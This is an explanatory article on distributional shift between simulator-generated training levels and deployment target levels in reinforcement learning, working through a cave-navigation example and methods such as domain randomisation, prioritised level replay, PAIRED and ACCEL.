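# Distributional Shift Between Training Levels and Target Levels in Reinforcement Learning

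## What are levels, and which distributions are being compared?

In reinforcement learning, a level is one instance of an environment, such as a single maze or racetrack. Distributional shift between training levels and target levels is a mismatch between the levels an agent trains on and the levels it has to handle once deployed. Agents usually train on levels that a simulator generates, and the simulator can generate many that are irrelevant to deployment.

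Reinforcement learning itself is a way of training a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and collects a numerical reward. A run from start to finish is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually discounted, so that a reward k steps away counts for γ^k of its face value, with γ a little below 1. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action, and training changes the policy so as to raise the expected return. Most agents in this literature also learn a value estimate, which is a prediction of the return still to come. (Several training methods use the error in that prediction to pick what the agent practises on next.)

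The agent often sees only part of its situation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, which has to rely on its own cameras and sensors because nobody can supply it with the live state of a whole city. In such cases the agent does better if it acts on the history of what it has seen, so designers commonly give it a network with memory.

### Levels and the cave example

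*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) uses "level" to mean an environment instance with its own configuration of whatever varies, such as the layout, the look of the objects and sometimes the physics. The term comes from video games but also applies to other environments. For a robot arm that stacks blocks, a level could be a combination of starting block positions, arm position and target formation. For the card game Hanabi, a level is the initial order of the deck.

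A simulator builds a level from parameters. The parameter space, X, is the set of all settings the simulator accepts, and each setting x in X fixes one level. Simulators differ in how much control the parameters give over a level's contents. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 game-like environments that generate each level from a random seed. A researcher can ask Procgen for level 4,071 but not for a level with fewer walls. Other simulators accept a direct description of what the level should contain.

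*DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulator of the second sort, a grid-navigation package named Minigrid, and its set-up makes a good running example. An informal account of the same research, *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the task as escaping from a cave, which is a grid of wall, empty floor, moss and lava tiles. The agent sees two tiles to each side and four ahead, knows which way it faces, and can step forward or turn. It gets a reward between 0 and 1 for reaching the exit, with more for a faster escape. The episode ends with no reward if the agent steps on lava or runs out of time. The parameters specify the type of each tile and the positions of the start and exit.

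In the caves this agent is meant for, moss tends to grow near the exit and lava tends to lie far from it. The agent doesn't know where the exit is, so these cues are its best guide, and the optimal policy searches mossy areas first and avoids areas with a lot of lava. The simulator, Minigrid, doesn't enforce this pattern, and can also generate caves with moss and lava scattered at random or with lava packed around the exit. Garcin and colleagues point out that a family of caves with the pattern reversed would also be a coherent task, but its optimal policy would be incompatible with the one they want.

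### The contextual Markov decision process

The standard formal model of a collection of levels is the contextual Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adopts as a common language for the field. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. The contextual version adds a context, which represents the seed or parameter setting. The context can alter the rewards, the dynamics, the starting state and what the agent observes, and it changes only between episodes.

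In the notation of Garcin and colleagues the context is the level's parameter setting x, and two ingredients matter for questions of shift:

- X_C, a subset of X, is the set of target levels, the ones the agent is meant to handle. Garcin and colleagues call these levels "in-context" and everything else in X "out-of-context".
- p(x) is the target distribution, which gives how often each target level turns up at deployment.

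The agent never observes x. This has an odd consequence: even if it could see every tile of its cave, it would still face a partially observed problem, because it would not be told which level of the collection it was in. Write V_x(π) for the expected return of policy π in level x. The quantity anyone deploying the agent cares about is then

J(π) = E[V_x(π)], with x drawn from p(x).

A policy's average performance depends on how often each level occurs as well as on which levels are in the set. Suppose a policy earns 0.9 in small caves and 0.3 in large ones. With the same set of target levels, its average is 0.84 if nine caves in ten are small and 0.36 if only one in ten is.

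Training optimises something else. The usual arrangement keeps a buffer Λ, which is a stored collection of levels, and samples level i from it with probability P_Λ(i). That is the training distribution, and training on it pushes up

Σ P_Λ(i) V_i(π), summed over the levels i in the buffer.

This has the same form as J(π), and the two are easy to confuse. P_Λ depends on the training method, which may revise it after every episode, while p(x) depends on the world the agent will enter. The table shows these distinctions for the caves.

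| | Symbol | In the cave example | What determines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the simulator can build | X | Any arrangement of tiles, sensible or not | The design of the simulator |
| What the agent trains on | P_Λ, over the buffer Λ | The caves that training loads, weighted by how often it loads them | The training method, from moment to moment |
| What the agent meets at deployment | p(x), over X_C | Caves with moss near the exit and lava far away | The application |

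Benchmarks have encouraged people to treat the simulator's output and the target as the same distribution. In the standard Procgen protocol, the agent trains on a fixed set of levels and is tested on the full distribution of levels the game can generate, so the two coincide by construction. Most research on level generation has made the same assumption. According to Garcin and colleagues, earlier work expected X_C to contain every solvable level in X, which they think rarely suits practical applications. Their framework allows X to contain several distinct tasks, only one of which is the target.

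Even that framework assumes that the target levels lie inside X. This can hold only approximately for a robot that trains in simulation and then works in a real building, because no simulator reproduces the building exactly. Kirk and colleagues handle this case by treating simulated and real environments as two separate groups of contexts within one larger collection. The assumption causes no problem for the caves, because the test caves come from the same simulator as the training caves.

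### Why anyone generates levels

The goal is zero-shot generalisation, which means good performance on unseen levels without further training. Kirk and colleagues apply this condition strictly, so the agent gets no practice in the test levels beforehand and no data from them. They give two practical reasons for studying this setting. First, current deep reinforcement learning often needs too many attempts, or makes too many dangerous mistakes, to learn during deployment. Second, if the stakes are high enough for someone to audit the policy before release, a policy that keeps learning would need a new audit after each update.

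So the practice has to happen beforehand in simulation, which requires levels, and levels for real applications are scarce. Each target level is a setting of the simulator's parameters that corresponds to something in the world, such as the plan of an actual cave, and somebody has to survey it or write it out by hand. Garcin and colleagues mention public collections of indoor scenes, city maps for autonomous driving and protein-docking problems, but note that all remain far smaller than the datasets available for text or images.

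Scarcity is a problem because agents mostly don't learn general lessons from a handful of examples. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports an extreme case in which agents trained on one human-designed level of a Zelda-like game came close to the maximum score on that level but often scored below a random policy on other levels. Training on four levels gave high scores on all four but only marginally better results on other levels.

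Larger experiments measured how many training levels an agent needs to generalise. The usual measure is the generalisation gap, the average return on the training levels minus the average return on held-out levels from the same distribution. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which a character must dodge obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained eight agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on an effectively unlimited supply, then repeated the experiment five times. Overfitting was substantial below 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000, and the agent with the unlimited supply did best. They also tested agents in random mazes where only the surrounding patch of cells is visible, which is close to the cave problem. A sizeable gap remained in the mazes even at 20,000 levels.

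The Procgen study by Cobbe and colleagues extended the test to 16 games, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to the small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. The informal account of the cave research overstates this slightly as "upwards of 10,000". The number of levels needed depends on both the game and the agent. In CoinRun, for example, a larger network did better on unseen levels at every training set size. Still, a project with a few hundred surveyed caves falls far short of these figures. Garcin and colleagues found a significant gap in their gridworld when the agent trained on 200 to 500 levels, and settled on 512 levels for training and 2,048 for testing.

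The problem is roughly memorisation. An agent that returns often enough to the same few hundred caves can learn to recognise a cave from its opening view and then follow a route that works only in that cave, without needing the moss. Garcin and colleagues looked for signs of this in Procgen agents trained on 200 levels sampled uniformly. They fitted a linear classifier to predict the current level from the agent's internal representation. It was right 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Across games and sampling methods, the generalisation gap tended to be wider when the representation held more information about level identity (a correlation of 0.6).

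They connect this to a bound that Bertrán and colleagues derived in 2020 by extending a result from supervised learning:

generalisation gap ≤ √( (2D² / |L|) × I(L; π) )

Here |L| is the number of training levels, and returns must lie between −D/2 and D/2. The last term, I(L; π), is the mutual information between the levels and the policy, which measures how much someone could infer about the current level from the agent's choice of actions. If that term stays constant, quadrupling the number of levels halves the bound. More levels should also shrink the term, since 10,000 caves are harder for a network of a given size to distinguish than 200. The bound gives only a maximum, so it doesn't predict the gap in a particular game, but it is consistent with the CoinRun and Procgen results.

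### Ways of getting more levels, and the trouble with them

If target levels are scarce and the simulator accepts any setting in X, the obvious solution is to have a computer choose the settings. Three approaches for doing this recur in the literature.

- Domain randomisation (DR) draws the parameters at random from fixed ranges, usually uniformly.
- Prioritised level replay (PLR) keeps a buffer of levels and replays more often those with high scores, for instance those where the agent's value estimate was furthest off.
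- Unsupervised environment design (UED) automatically adapts the training levels to the agent as it learns, without being told the target.

The original PLR only selects levels, as *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) stresses, though later methods add a generator. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still build on its buffer and scoring rule. The boundaries of UED are less settled. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), who introduced the term in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, count domain randomisation (DR) as a simple case of it, and so does Samvelyan. The narrower sense, which excludes DR, is more useful for discussing shift, because DR draws levels the same way whatever the agent has learned, while an adaptive method can change the training distribution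 as the agent improves.

Many UED methods look for levels with high regret. Regret is the best return achievable in a level minus the return the agent gets there:

Regret_x(π) = max V_x(π′) − V_x(π), with the maximum taken over all policies π′.

If the quickest escape from a cave gives a return of 0.95 and the agent averages 0.40, its regret in that cave is 0.55. If a wall seals off the exit, every policy gets a return of zero and the regret is zero, so a search for high regret does not favor impossible caves. In practice, nobody knows the best achievable return in a new level, so the methods use estimates.

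One reason to do without a target is convenience. Dennis and colleagues describe a robot that must pick objects out of a warehouse bin. Its developers may not know how the objects typically lie, and even if they knew every awkward arrangement, they could spend a long time specifying the distribution. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, adds that plain randomisation also makes arbitrary assumptions about the distribution, and becomes less likely to produce useful levels as the space of designs grows. With an automatic method, the developers supply the simulator and its free parameters, and the method generates as many levels as the computing budget allows.

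That addresses |L|. But the generalisation gap compares training levels with held-out levels when both come from p(x), and a generator that works from X alone has no information about p(x). It may well end up producing caves with lava around the exit if those are harder for the agent. An agent trained on 10,000 such caves need not overfit in the ordinary sense, and could do about as well in a new cave from the same generator. But it would also have learned to look for the exit near the lava, and would do the same in caves where the exit is in the moss.

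## Why are the target levels usually a small part of what the simulator can build?

A generator with no information about the target levels can still produce them by chance. How often this happens depends on their share of the parameter space, which is probably very small in practical applications.

### From every setting to the target levels

Most settings of the cave simulator produce useless grids. Garcin and colleagues call a level valid if it has exactly one start and one exit, and solvable if a walkable path joins them. The target levels are the solvable caves that also have the right pattern of moss and lava. The researchers measure distance along walkable tiles, so moss separated from the exit by only a wall may still be far from it.

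| Set | Condition | How to check it | A cave that gets this far and no further |
|---|---|---|---|
| All settings | Every tile has a type | Nothing to check | A grid with two exits |
| Valid levels | Exactly one start and one exit | Count the tiles | An exit enclosed by walls |
| Solvable levels | A walkable path from start to exit | Search for a path | Lava near the exit, moss far away |
| Target levels | Moss tends to lie near the exit, lava far from it | Requires knowledge of the application | |

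Each condition can rule out many of the possible levels. Suppose a program picks every tile of a 15×15 grid at random from six types (wall, lava, moss, empty floor, start and exit). The chance that the grid has exactly one start and one exit is about 1 in 10^36. The designer can easily fix this by giving the start and exit their own coordinates and choosing the remaining tiles at random from the other four types, so that every grid has exactly one of each.

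Solvability is harder to build into a level generator. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) studied agents that receive an instruction with each level, such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". When they drew instructions and levels independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable. For example, an instruction might be to open a red door in a level that has no doors. Restricting each instruction to objects present in the level raised the share to 83.4%. Some pairs were still unsolvable, for instance because the key to a door was out of reach, and the researchers note that guaranteeing solvability may require solving each problem while generating it.

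An agent trained on random pairs solved almost nothing when 2.7% of the pairs were solvable, but when 83.4% were, it reached about 92% on hand-designed test problems and matched the agents trained with adaptive methods. The adaptive methods had done nearly as well even when solvable pairs were rare, because they store problems with high estimated regret, and an unsolvable problem has zero regret. The solvable share of their buffers rose towards 100% during training.

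So an adaptive method can narrow all settings down to the solvable ones without outside help. The last step in the table is different, because nothing in the simulator or the agent's score distinguishes the target levels from other solvable ones. A cave with lava around the exit, for example, is the wrong sort of cave, but it is solvable and may well have high regret.

### What benchmarks count as the target

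Research on UED mostly avoids this problem by defining its goal as generalisation to all levels. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues describe the goal as training agents that generalise across all possible parameterisations. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026), in which a level is a traffic scenario, defines UED as a way to speed up learning a policy that generalises across all levels.

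Some evaluations follow the same convention. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) draw 10,000 random levels, keep to solvable ones, and run the agent ten times in each. They then rerun it on the few percent of levels where it did worst to get an unbiased success rate. They propose this as a replacement for the usual small set of hand-designed test levels, which they argue are arbitrary and don't test whether UED produces agents that can cope with the worst solvable cases. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) also reports results on the worst solvable levels.

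The complaint about hand-designed levels is fair, but a random sample of solvable levels isn't neutral either, because its make-up depends on the program someone chose to draw the levels. The sample represents deployment only if the agent will meet levels in roughly the proportions that the program produces.

Garcin and colleagues object to this convention because the target levels in applications often correspond to a small and highly structured region of the parameter space. They don't survey real applications, and they designed the cave task to have this property, so it isn't independent evidence. But the kinds of data involved make the claim plausible. For example, a vector map of a city's roads is a list of points and lines, and very few such lists look like a city.

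### A counting example

Some rough numbers for the caves show how quickly even a loose rule narrows the space. They are an illustration, not a measurement.

Ignoring the start and exit, a 15×15 grid with four possible types for each of its 225 tiles has 4^225 layouts, or about 10^135. Among caves with ten moss tiles and ten lava tiles, suppose that a cave fits the target pattern if at least eight moss tiles are in the half nearer the exit and at least eight lava tiles are in the farther half.

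If the moss tiles are placed at random, each has about an even chance of landing in the nearer half. Of the 2^10 = 1,024 equally likely outcomes, 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 put eight, nine or ten tiles there, which is a probability of 5.5%. The lava condition is the mirror image and has the same probability, so the chance that a random cave meets both conditions is about 0.055 × 0.055, or 0.3%, which is roughly one cave in 330.

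The share falls as the caves get more complicated. With twenty tiles of each kind and the same 80% requirement (at least sixteen in the correct half), the probability is 0.6% for the moss and 0.0035% for both together, or about one cave in 29,000. The probability drops because a chance deviation this far from an even split becomes rarer as the number of tiles grows.

These figures probably overstate the share, because the example ignores layout, and tiles scattered at random would hardly ever form the corridors and chambers of a cave. Garcin and colleagues built their caves with wave function collapse, an algorithm that fills a grid so that its local arrangement follows constraints taken from a small sample pattern. They used four sample patterns for the training and test caves. They also put the start at the median walking distance from the exit, so that caves of the same size and pattern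 would be about equally difficult.

Even at the generous figure of 0.3%, a benchmark that samples 10,000 caves from all the solvable ones would include only about 30 that fit the pattern. An agent could fail in all of them and lose only 0.3 percentage points from its average success rate.

### Few levels or little probability

It would be wrong to conclude that there are only a few target levels. If 0.3% of all the layouts qualified, there would still be about 10^133 of them, far more than any agent could visit. "Small" here means that the target levels make up a small share of what a particular generator produces. If q(x) is the probability that the generator proposes setting x, the relevant quantity is

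share = P(x is in X_C), with x drawn from q.

It takes 1/share draws on average to get one target level. The share depends on the generator as well as the target, so drawing caves differently could raise it without changing the simulator or the set of target levels.

Levels in the target set also differ in how likely they are, which p(x) describes. Garcin and colleagues made 448 caves, which they call edge cases, that follow the rule about moss and lava and so belong to the target set. But their moss is two to five times sparser than in the training caves, half of them also have two to five times as much lava, and their layouts come from 14 sample patterns that the training caves don't use. Such a cave would have a close to zero chance of appearing in the original training set.

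A rare target level like this adds almost nothing to the average return J(π), though it may matter a great deal to someone whose robot ends up in one. It also differs from a cave with the pattern reversed, even if both are equally unlikely to appear in a sample of target caves. In the rare level, the agent's usual method of following the moss is still right but harder to carry out, whereas in the reversed cave it leads the agent away from the exit.

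### How a choice of parameters can hide variety

So far, the target levels have been a small share of what the simulator can build because they obey a rule that random levels break. Ordinary target levels can also be a small share if the simulator's parameters are awkward.

*Enabling Adaptive Agent Training in Open-Ended Simulators by Targeting Diversity* (Costales and Nikolaidis, 2024) constructs a clear example from GridNav, a small navigation task. The agent starts in the center of a grid and has to find a goal cell. It loses 0.1 for each step until it reaches the goal, when it gains 1. A level is just a goal position, which would normally take two numbers to describe, a column and a height.

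Costales and Nikolaidis instead set the goal's height through k parameters, which they call genes. Each gene is −1, 0 or 1. The simulator adds up the genes and scales the sum to the height of the grid, rounding down. All the original heights remain possible, but as k grows, random genes tend to cancel out and the goal ends up near the middle row.

For k = 24 the effect is strong. If the three values are equally likely, each gene has a variance of 2/3, so the sum has a variance of 24 × 2/3 = 16 and a standard deviation of 4. The possible sums run from −24 to 24, so the extremes are six standard deviations from the center. Of the 3^24 settings (about 282 billion), roughly 28 billion add up to zero and exactly one adds up to 24. Fewer than one draw in 200 gives a sum of at least 12 or at most −12, although such sums make up about half of the possible values.

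An agent that must find goals at every height therefore has a target that covers the whole grid, and random settings still leave most of it nearly unvisited. Costales and Nikolaidis say that UED methods rely on parameters being "well-behaved", meaning that random choices or small changes usually produce meaningfully different levels. If they don't, a method that tests the agent on each new level spends most of its time on near-duplicates. (The two researchers built a search method called DIVA to get around this.)

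They made similar changes to two other tasks. In Alchemy, an artificial chemistry game, a stone has a hidden state with three coordinates, each 0 or 1. They set each coordinate to 1 only if all eight of its genes were 1, which has a 1 in 256 chance if the genes are random bits. In a car-racing task, they squeezed the useful positions of the points that shape the track into a region 32 times smaller, and random tracks had few bends.

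The researchers acknowledge that all three cases are contrived, and the cases show what can go wrong but not how often it does. They had to contrive them, they explain, because people rarely release a simulator for this kind of research without first choosing its parameters carefully. Random settings therefore tend to produce sensible, varied levels on an ordinary benchmark, because a designer has already brought the parameter space closer to the target. A simulator written for some other purpose may not have been designed with the same care.

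### The manifold hypothesis

The extreme case is a simulator that reads its levels from free-form text. *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, the informal account of the cave research, gives the example of a robotics simulator whose parameter space is the set of all YAML files. YAML is a plain-text format for configuration files, and one file might list the objects in a room with their positions and weights. Almost none of the possible files describe a room, and most of those that do would put furniture in mid-air or inside the walls. No search could cover such a space efficiently without prior knowledge of what a sensible file looks like.

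According to the same account, the situation is better than it sounds because of the manifold hypothesis, the idea that natural data occupy a small, orderly part of the space of all possible data. For example, almost every grid of random pixels looks like static, while real photographs share regularities such as edges, surfaces and shadows. Applied to levels, the hypothesis is that the settings anyone cares about form a small but highly structured set within a much larger parameter space.

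The target levels are a small part of what the simulator can build, but they share structure, so a few hundred real caves contain information about caves nobody has surveyed. Without that structure, examples of target levels would not help anyone find more, and somebody would have to list every level by hand.

The structure of the target levels may not be visible in any single parameter. If target caves had, say, fewer than 30 lava tiles, a designer who knew this could narrow the ranges used for domain randomisation. But no set of ranges for individual tiles can express the rule about moss. Whether a tile is a suitable place for moss depends on its walking distance to the exit, which can be almost anywhere, and that distance depends on where all the walls are.

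"Manifold" is also a loose term here. In mathematics it means a smooth surface, on which a short step from one point leads to another point of the same kind. A grid of tiles isn't smooth in that way, since changing one floor tile to wall can cut off the exit. For levels, the hypothesis is best read as assuming that target levels share regularities a program could learn from examples. That assumption is reasonable for building plans and street maps, which people draw according to conventions, but the account doesn't test it.

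### Several tasks in one parameter space

In the caves, some levels outside the target belong to a task that conflicts with the intended one, so practicing on them can teach the agent harmful behavior. A small target would be less of a problem if the other levels were merely irrelevant, because the agent would only waste practice on them.

If we swap "nearer" and "farther" in the counting example, the same calculation gives the number of caves with moss far from the exit and lava close to it. These caves are as common as the target caves, at about 0.3% each, and the remaining 99.4% fit neither pattern. Someone who studied only the simulator would have no reason to conclude that moss is supposed to mark the exit, because that information comes only from the caves where the agent will work.

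This also affects the evaluation on random solvable levels. An agent that has learned to follow moss is doing what its designers want, but a sample of 10,000 random caves would contain about 30 where following moss takes it the wrong way. Those caves would tend to be among its worst levels, so the test would count a correct specialisation as a lack of robustness.

This kind of conflict can't arise in Procgen, because its seeds give the user no control over a level's content. *How the Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-Shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the cave research, notes that the only task anyone can define in Procgen is the whole set of levels with every seed equally likely. The paper therefore uses Minigrid for its experiments on level generation.

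A space of levels can also include several tasks without conflict if the agent is told which one it faces. The agents that Furelos-Blanco and colleagues trained receive their instruction as an input, so they can go to the ball in one episode and avoid it in the next. The cave agent has no such input, and the few tiles of moss and lava it sees look the same whichever pattern the cave follows.

### The case for a very broad target

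Some researchers want an agent that can handle nearly every level its simulator can produce. Their target is all solvable levels, so the argument about small targets doesn't apply to them.

The best evidence for this approach comes from tasks in which broad training carries over to hand-made levels. *Kinetix* (2024) trains agents on randomly generated physics-based control tasks in three sizes and tests them on hand-made tasks they have never seen. It uses a training method from Rutherford and colleagues that concentrates on levels the agent solves sometimes but not always. The agent quickly learned to solve most of the hand-made tasks in the smallest size and solved a number of them in the middle size. Progress was slow and uneven in the largest size. The researchers suggest this is partly because bigger random levels are more often unsolvable. So even a very broad target seems to become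 a smaller share of the space as levels grow.

Mazes give a similar result. In *PACE*, Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 15×15 mazes with about 74 randomly placed obstacles each, then tested them on 12 mazes designed by people. The goal was to maximise average return over a test distribution unknown during training, so the 12 mazes did not influence the choice of training levels. With every method compared, agents solved an easy four-room maze in at least 84% of attempts. Across all 12 mazes, the paper's own method had an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) of 96.4%, compared with 80.8% for the next best method. Agents trained with the paper's method also solved 72.3% of 51×51 mazes, which have more than ten times the area of the training mazes.

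So broad random training can prepare an agent for a small, structured target that was not used in training. This is probably because mazes contain no misleading cues. Walls block the way in every maze, and a policy that searches thoroughly and avoids retracing its steps is useful in both random clutter and a tidy labyrinth. The same could hold for much of physics-based control, where objects fall and collide by the same rules in every level. The caves are different because the best response to a patch of lava depends on which family of caves the agent is in.

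Simulators also differ in how many of their levels are worth practising on. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* compares methods on Craftax, an open-ended survival game with many floors, enemies and long-term objectives. A method that selects from a fixed buffer of levels did about as well there as one that keeps updating its buffer. The paper's explanation is that Craftax has a higher density of "good" levels. Drawing levels from the whole space does little harm in such an environment. Rutherford and colleagues expect it to be a problem in very large spaces, where random generation may hardly ever produce a valid level. They list this as a limitation of their own method and most of its competitors.

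Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the agent is for. The informal account of the cave research suggests that UED may need a different theory for zero-shot transfer than for open-ended learning, in which an agent faces new challenges indefinitely. Rutherford and colleagues similarly describe training for a known target distribution as a different problem from UED. Preparing an agent for one particular kind of cave is a third problem, because the target is specific but its distribution is usually unknown.

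## How do level generators move the training distribution?

A training method proposes levels, chooses which to keep, and sets how often the agent trains on each. The training distribution can drift from the target at any of these steps. Prioritised level replay can avoid drift at the first step by using a fixed set of target levels, but it still changes how often the agent trains on each one. The other four methods below propose levels without using the target distribution p(x).

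### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation (DR) shifts the training distribution away from the target as soon as it generates levels. In the version that Garcin and colleagues ran on the caves, a program placed the start and exit at random, then scattered a total of 0 to 60 wall, moss and lava tiles over the grid. Because the position of a moss tile doesn't depend on where the exit is, moss is no more common near the exit than elsewhere across many such caves, so an agent has no reason to follow it.

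The layouts are also wrong, because even 60 tiles leave most of a 15×15 grid empty. The agent practises crossing open rooms with scattered obstacles instead of navigating corridors.

Because DR takes no account of what the agent has learned, its mismatch with the target is there from the start and doesn't grow.

### Prioritised level replay on a fixed set

Now suppose that somebody has surveyed 512 target caves and the agent trains only on those. Every proposal is then a target level, and prioritised level replay (PLR) changes only how often each cave comes up. In the original method of Jiang and colleagues, the chance of replaying level i is a mix of two distributions:

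P_replay(i) = (1 − ρ) P_S(i) + ρ P_C(i)

P_S(i) = h(S_i)^(1/β) / Σ h(S_j)^(1/β), where h(S_i) = 1/rank(S_i)

P_C(i) = (c − C_i) / Σ (c − C_j)

Both sums run over all the levels j that the agent has already seen.

- S_i is the level's score, which is the average size of the error in the agent's value estimates during its latest episode there. The highest score has rank 1.
- β is the temperature. A lower temperature concentrates the draws on the top ranks.
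- c is the number of episodes so far, and C_i is the episode in which the agent last played level i. The difference is the level's staleness.
- ρ is the share of replay draws that depend on staleness instead of score.

The mix includes a staleness term because each level's score dates from the agent's last visit, and the agent has since changed. On Procgen, Jiang and colleagues got improvements only when the mix included both the score and staleness terms.

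For the caves, Garcin and colleagues used a temperature β of 0.1 and a staleness share of 0.3. The exponent 1/β is then 10, so the weights, 1/rank^10, fall very quickly with rank. The table gives the resulting chances for 512 caves, assuming for simplicity that all are equally stale.

| Rank of cave | Weight, 1/rank^10 | Draws due to score | Draws due to staleness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69.93% | 0.06% | 70.0% |
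| 2 | 1/1,024 | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1/59,049 | 0.001% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 100 | 1/10^20 | practically 0% | 0.06% | 0.06% |

Uniform sampling would give every cave 0.2% of draws, so the top cave gets about 360 times its uniform share. From the third rank down, the score hardly matters, and the agent sees a cave only because it hasn't been there for a while. Most of this skew comes from the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the weights would be 1/rank, and the top cave would get about 10% of draws.

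The 70% holds only at that moment. After the agent replays the top cave, the method computes a new score, and if the value estimate has improved, another cave ranks first. Over thousands of episodes, the draws spread across all the caves that have ranked first, but they still favour caves whose returns the agent finds hard to predict.

Garcin and colleagues found that this tilt held back the agent's average return on its training levels in Miner, one of the Procgen games.

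### Robust PLR

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* turned PLR into a way of finding new levels. In this variant, robust PLR, a random generator proposes a level and the agent plays it once without learning from it. The level enters the buffer if its score is high enough, pushing out a lower-scoring one. The agent learns only from levels that the method replays from the buffer. (Training on less data sounds wasteful, but *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* needs this restriction for a worst-case guarantee.)

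For the caves, domain randomization (DR) generated the random proposals, half of the episodes used new caves, and the buffer held 4,000 caves. The training distribution therefore moves away from the target twice, first through the random proposals and then through the selection of high-scoring levels.

Selecting high-scoring levels can't easily make up for a generator that rarely proposes target levels. In the counting example, a generous estimate was that 0.3% of random caves fit the target pattern. If target caves were ten times as likely as others to score high enough for the buffer, they would still make up only about 3% of it. To make up half, they would have to be about 330 times as likely to get in. If they were less likely than others to get in, their share would fall below 0.3%.

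Selecting high-scoring levels can also move the training distribution closer to the target levels. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* includes a car-racing task in which random tracks have few sharp turns. Robust PLR selected the most challenging of these tracks, which looked more like the human-designed Formula 1 circuits in the test set. Difficulty is a reasonable guide in this task because real circuits are harder than random tracks in much the same way as the selected tracks are.

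### PAIRED

PAIRED, a method from Dennis and colleagues, trains the level generator instead of searching random levels. It has three learners: the agent the designers care about (the protagonist), a second agent (the antagonist), and the generator, which sets the level's parameters.

1. The generator builds a level.
2. Both agents play it several times.
3. The generator receives a reward equal to the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
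4. All three learners update.

If the antagonist's best return for escaping a cave is 0.9 and the protagonist's average return is 0.2, the generator's reward is 0.7. This difference estimates regret, using the antagonist's best return in place of the best achievable return. The generator gets no reward for an unsolvable cave because neither agent can escape.

The training distribution again moves away from the target when levels are proposed, but here the proposals change as the generator learns. The generator keeps producing levels that create a performance gap between the two agents, and that gap may have little to do with a useful skill. In the car-racing task, PAIRED often ended up generating simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist.

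Learned generators also tend to produce too little variety, according to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026). One difficulty is that a generator usually places every tile before the agent moves and then receives a single reward for the whole level, so it's hard to learn which tiles mattered. The paper's method, DEGen, generates each part of a level only when the agent is about to see it, which allows a reward at each step. This makes the generator easier to train, but the reward still depends entirely on the agent's performance.

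### ACCEL

ACCEL, described in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), keeps robust PLR's buffer and adds an editor. The agent trains on a level from the buffer, the editor makes a few random changes to that level, and the agent plays the edited version without learning from it. If the edited version scores high enough, it joins the buffer and can be edited again. The method assumes that regret varies smoothly, so levels similar to a high-regret level probably have high regret too.

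Each departure from the target is small, but nothing moves later generations back toward it. In the cave experiments, the edits in each generation could change three randomly chosen tiles to any other type, and two further steps replaced the start or exit if an earlier change had removed it. If all three changes happened in every generation, the chance that a given tile on a 15×15 grid would remain unedited after 50 generations is (224/225)^150, or about 51%, so roughly half of the original tiles would have been changed at least once.

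The exit has the same 49% chance of having disappeared at some point. If its replacement is placed elsewhere, the distance from every moss and lava tile to the exit changes, and a cave that fitted the pattern may no longer fit it.

Starting ACCEL from good levels doesn't keep the levels it generates close to the target levels. Garcin and colleagues filled the buffer with the 512 training caves at the start, and the edited levels still drifted away quickly.

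The same accumulation helps if the target levels are harder. In maze experiments by Parker-Holder and colleagues, ACCEL started from empty rooms but soon produced mazes with far more blocks and longer solutions than the other methods did. Its agents solved 53% of 51×51 mazes, compared with 25% for robust PLR.

### Three kinds of shift

These mechanisms can produce three kinds of mismatch between the training distribution and the target.

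- Changed weights: the agent trains on target levels, but in the wrong proportions.
- Off-target levels: the agent trains on levels that it will never meet at deployment.
- Missing levels: the agent never trains on some target levels at all.

An invented example shows all three together.

| Family of caves | Share at deployment | Share in training | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, moss near the exit | 60% | 20% | Changed weights |
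| Large, moss near the exit | 30% | 25% | Changed weights |
| Very little moss, all near the exit | 10% | 0% | Missing levels |
| Moss scattered at random | 0% | 55% | Off-target levels |

PLR on a fixed set of target caves can shift the training distribution only by changing the caves' weights. It can't add off-target levels, and if a family of caves is missing, that is because nobody surveyed a cave from it. The other four methods can change weights, add off-target levels and leave out target levels.

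Any finite buffer of training levels omits nearly all of the target levels. Most of these omissions don't matter, because an agent can generalise from one small cave to another. They matter when a whole family of levels is missing and success in it requires a skill that the agent can't learn from the other levels.

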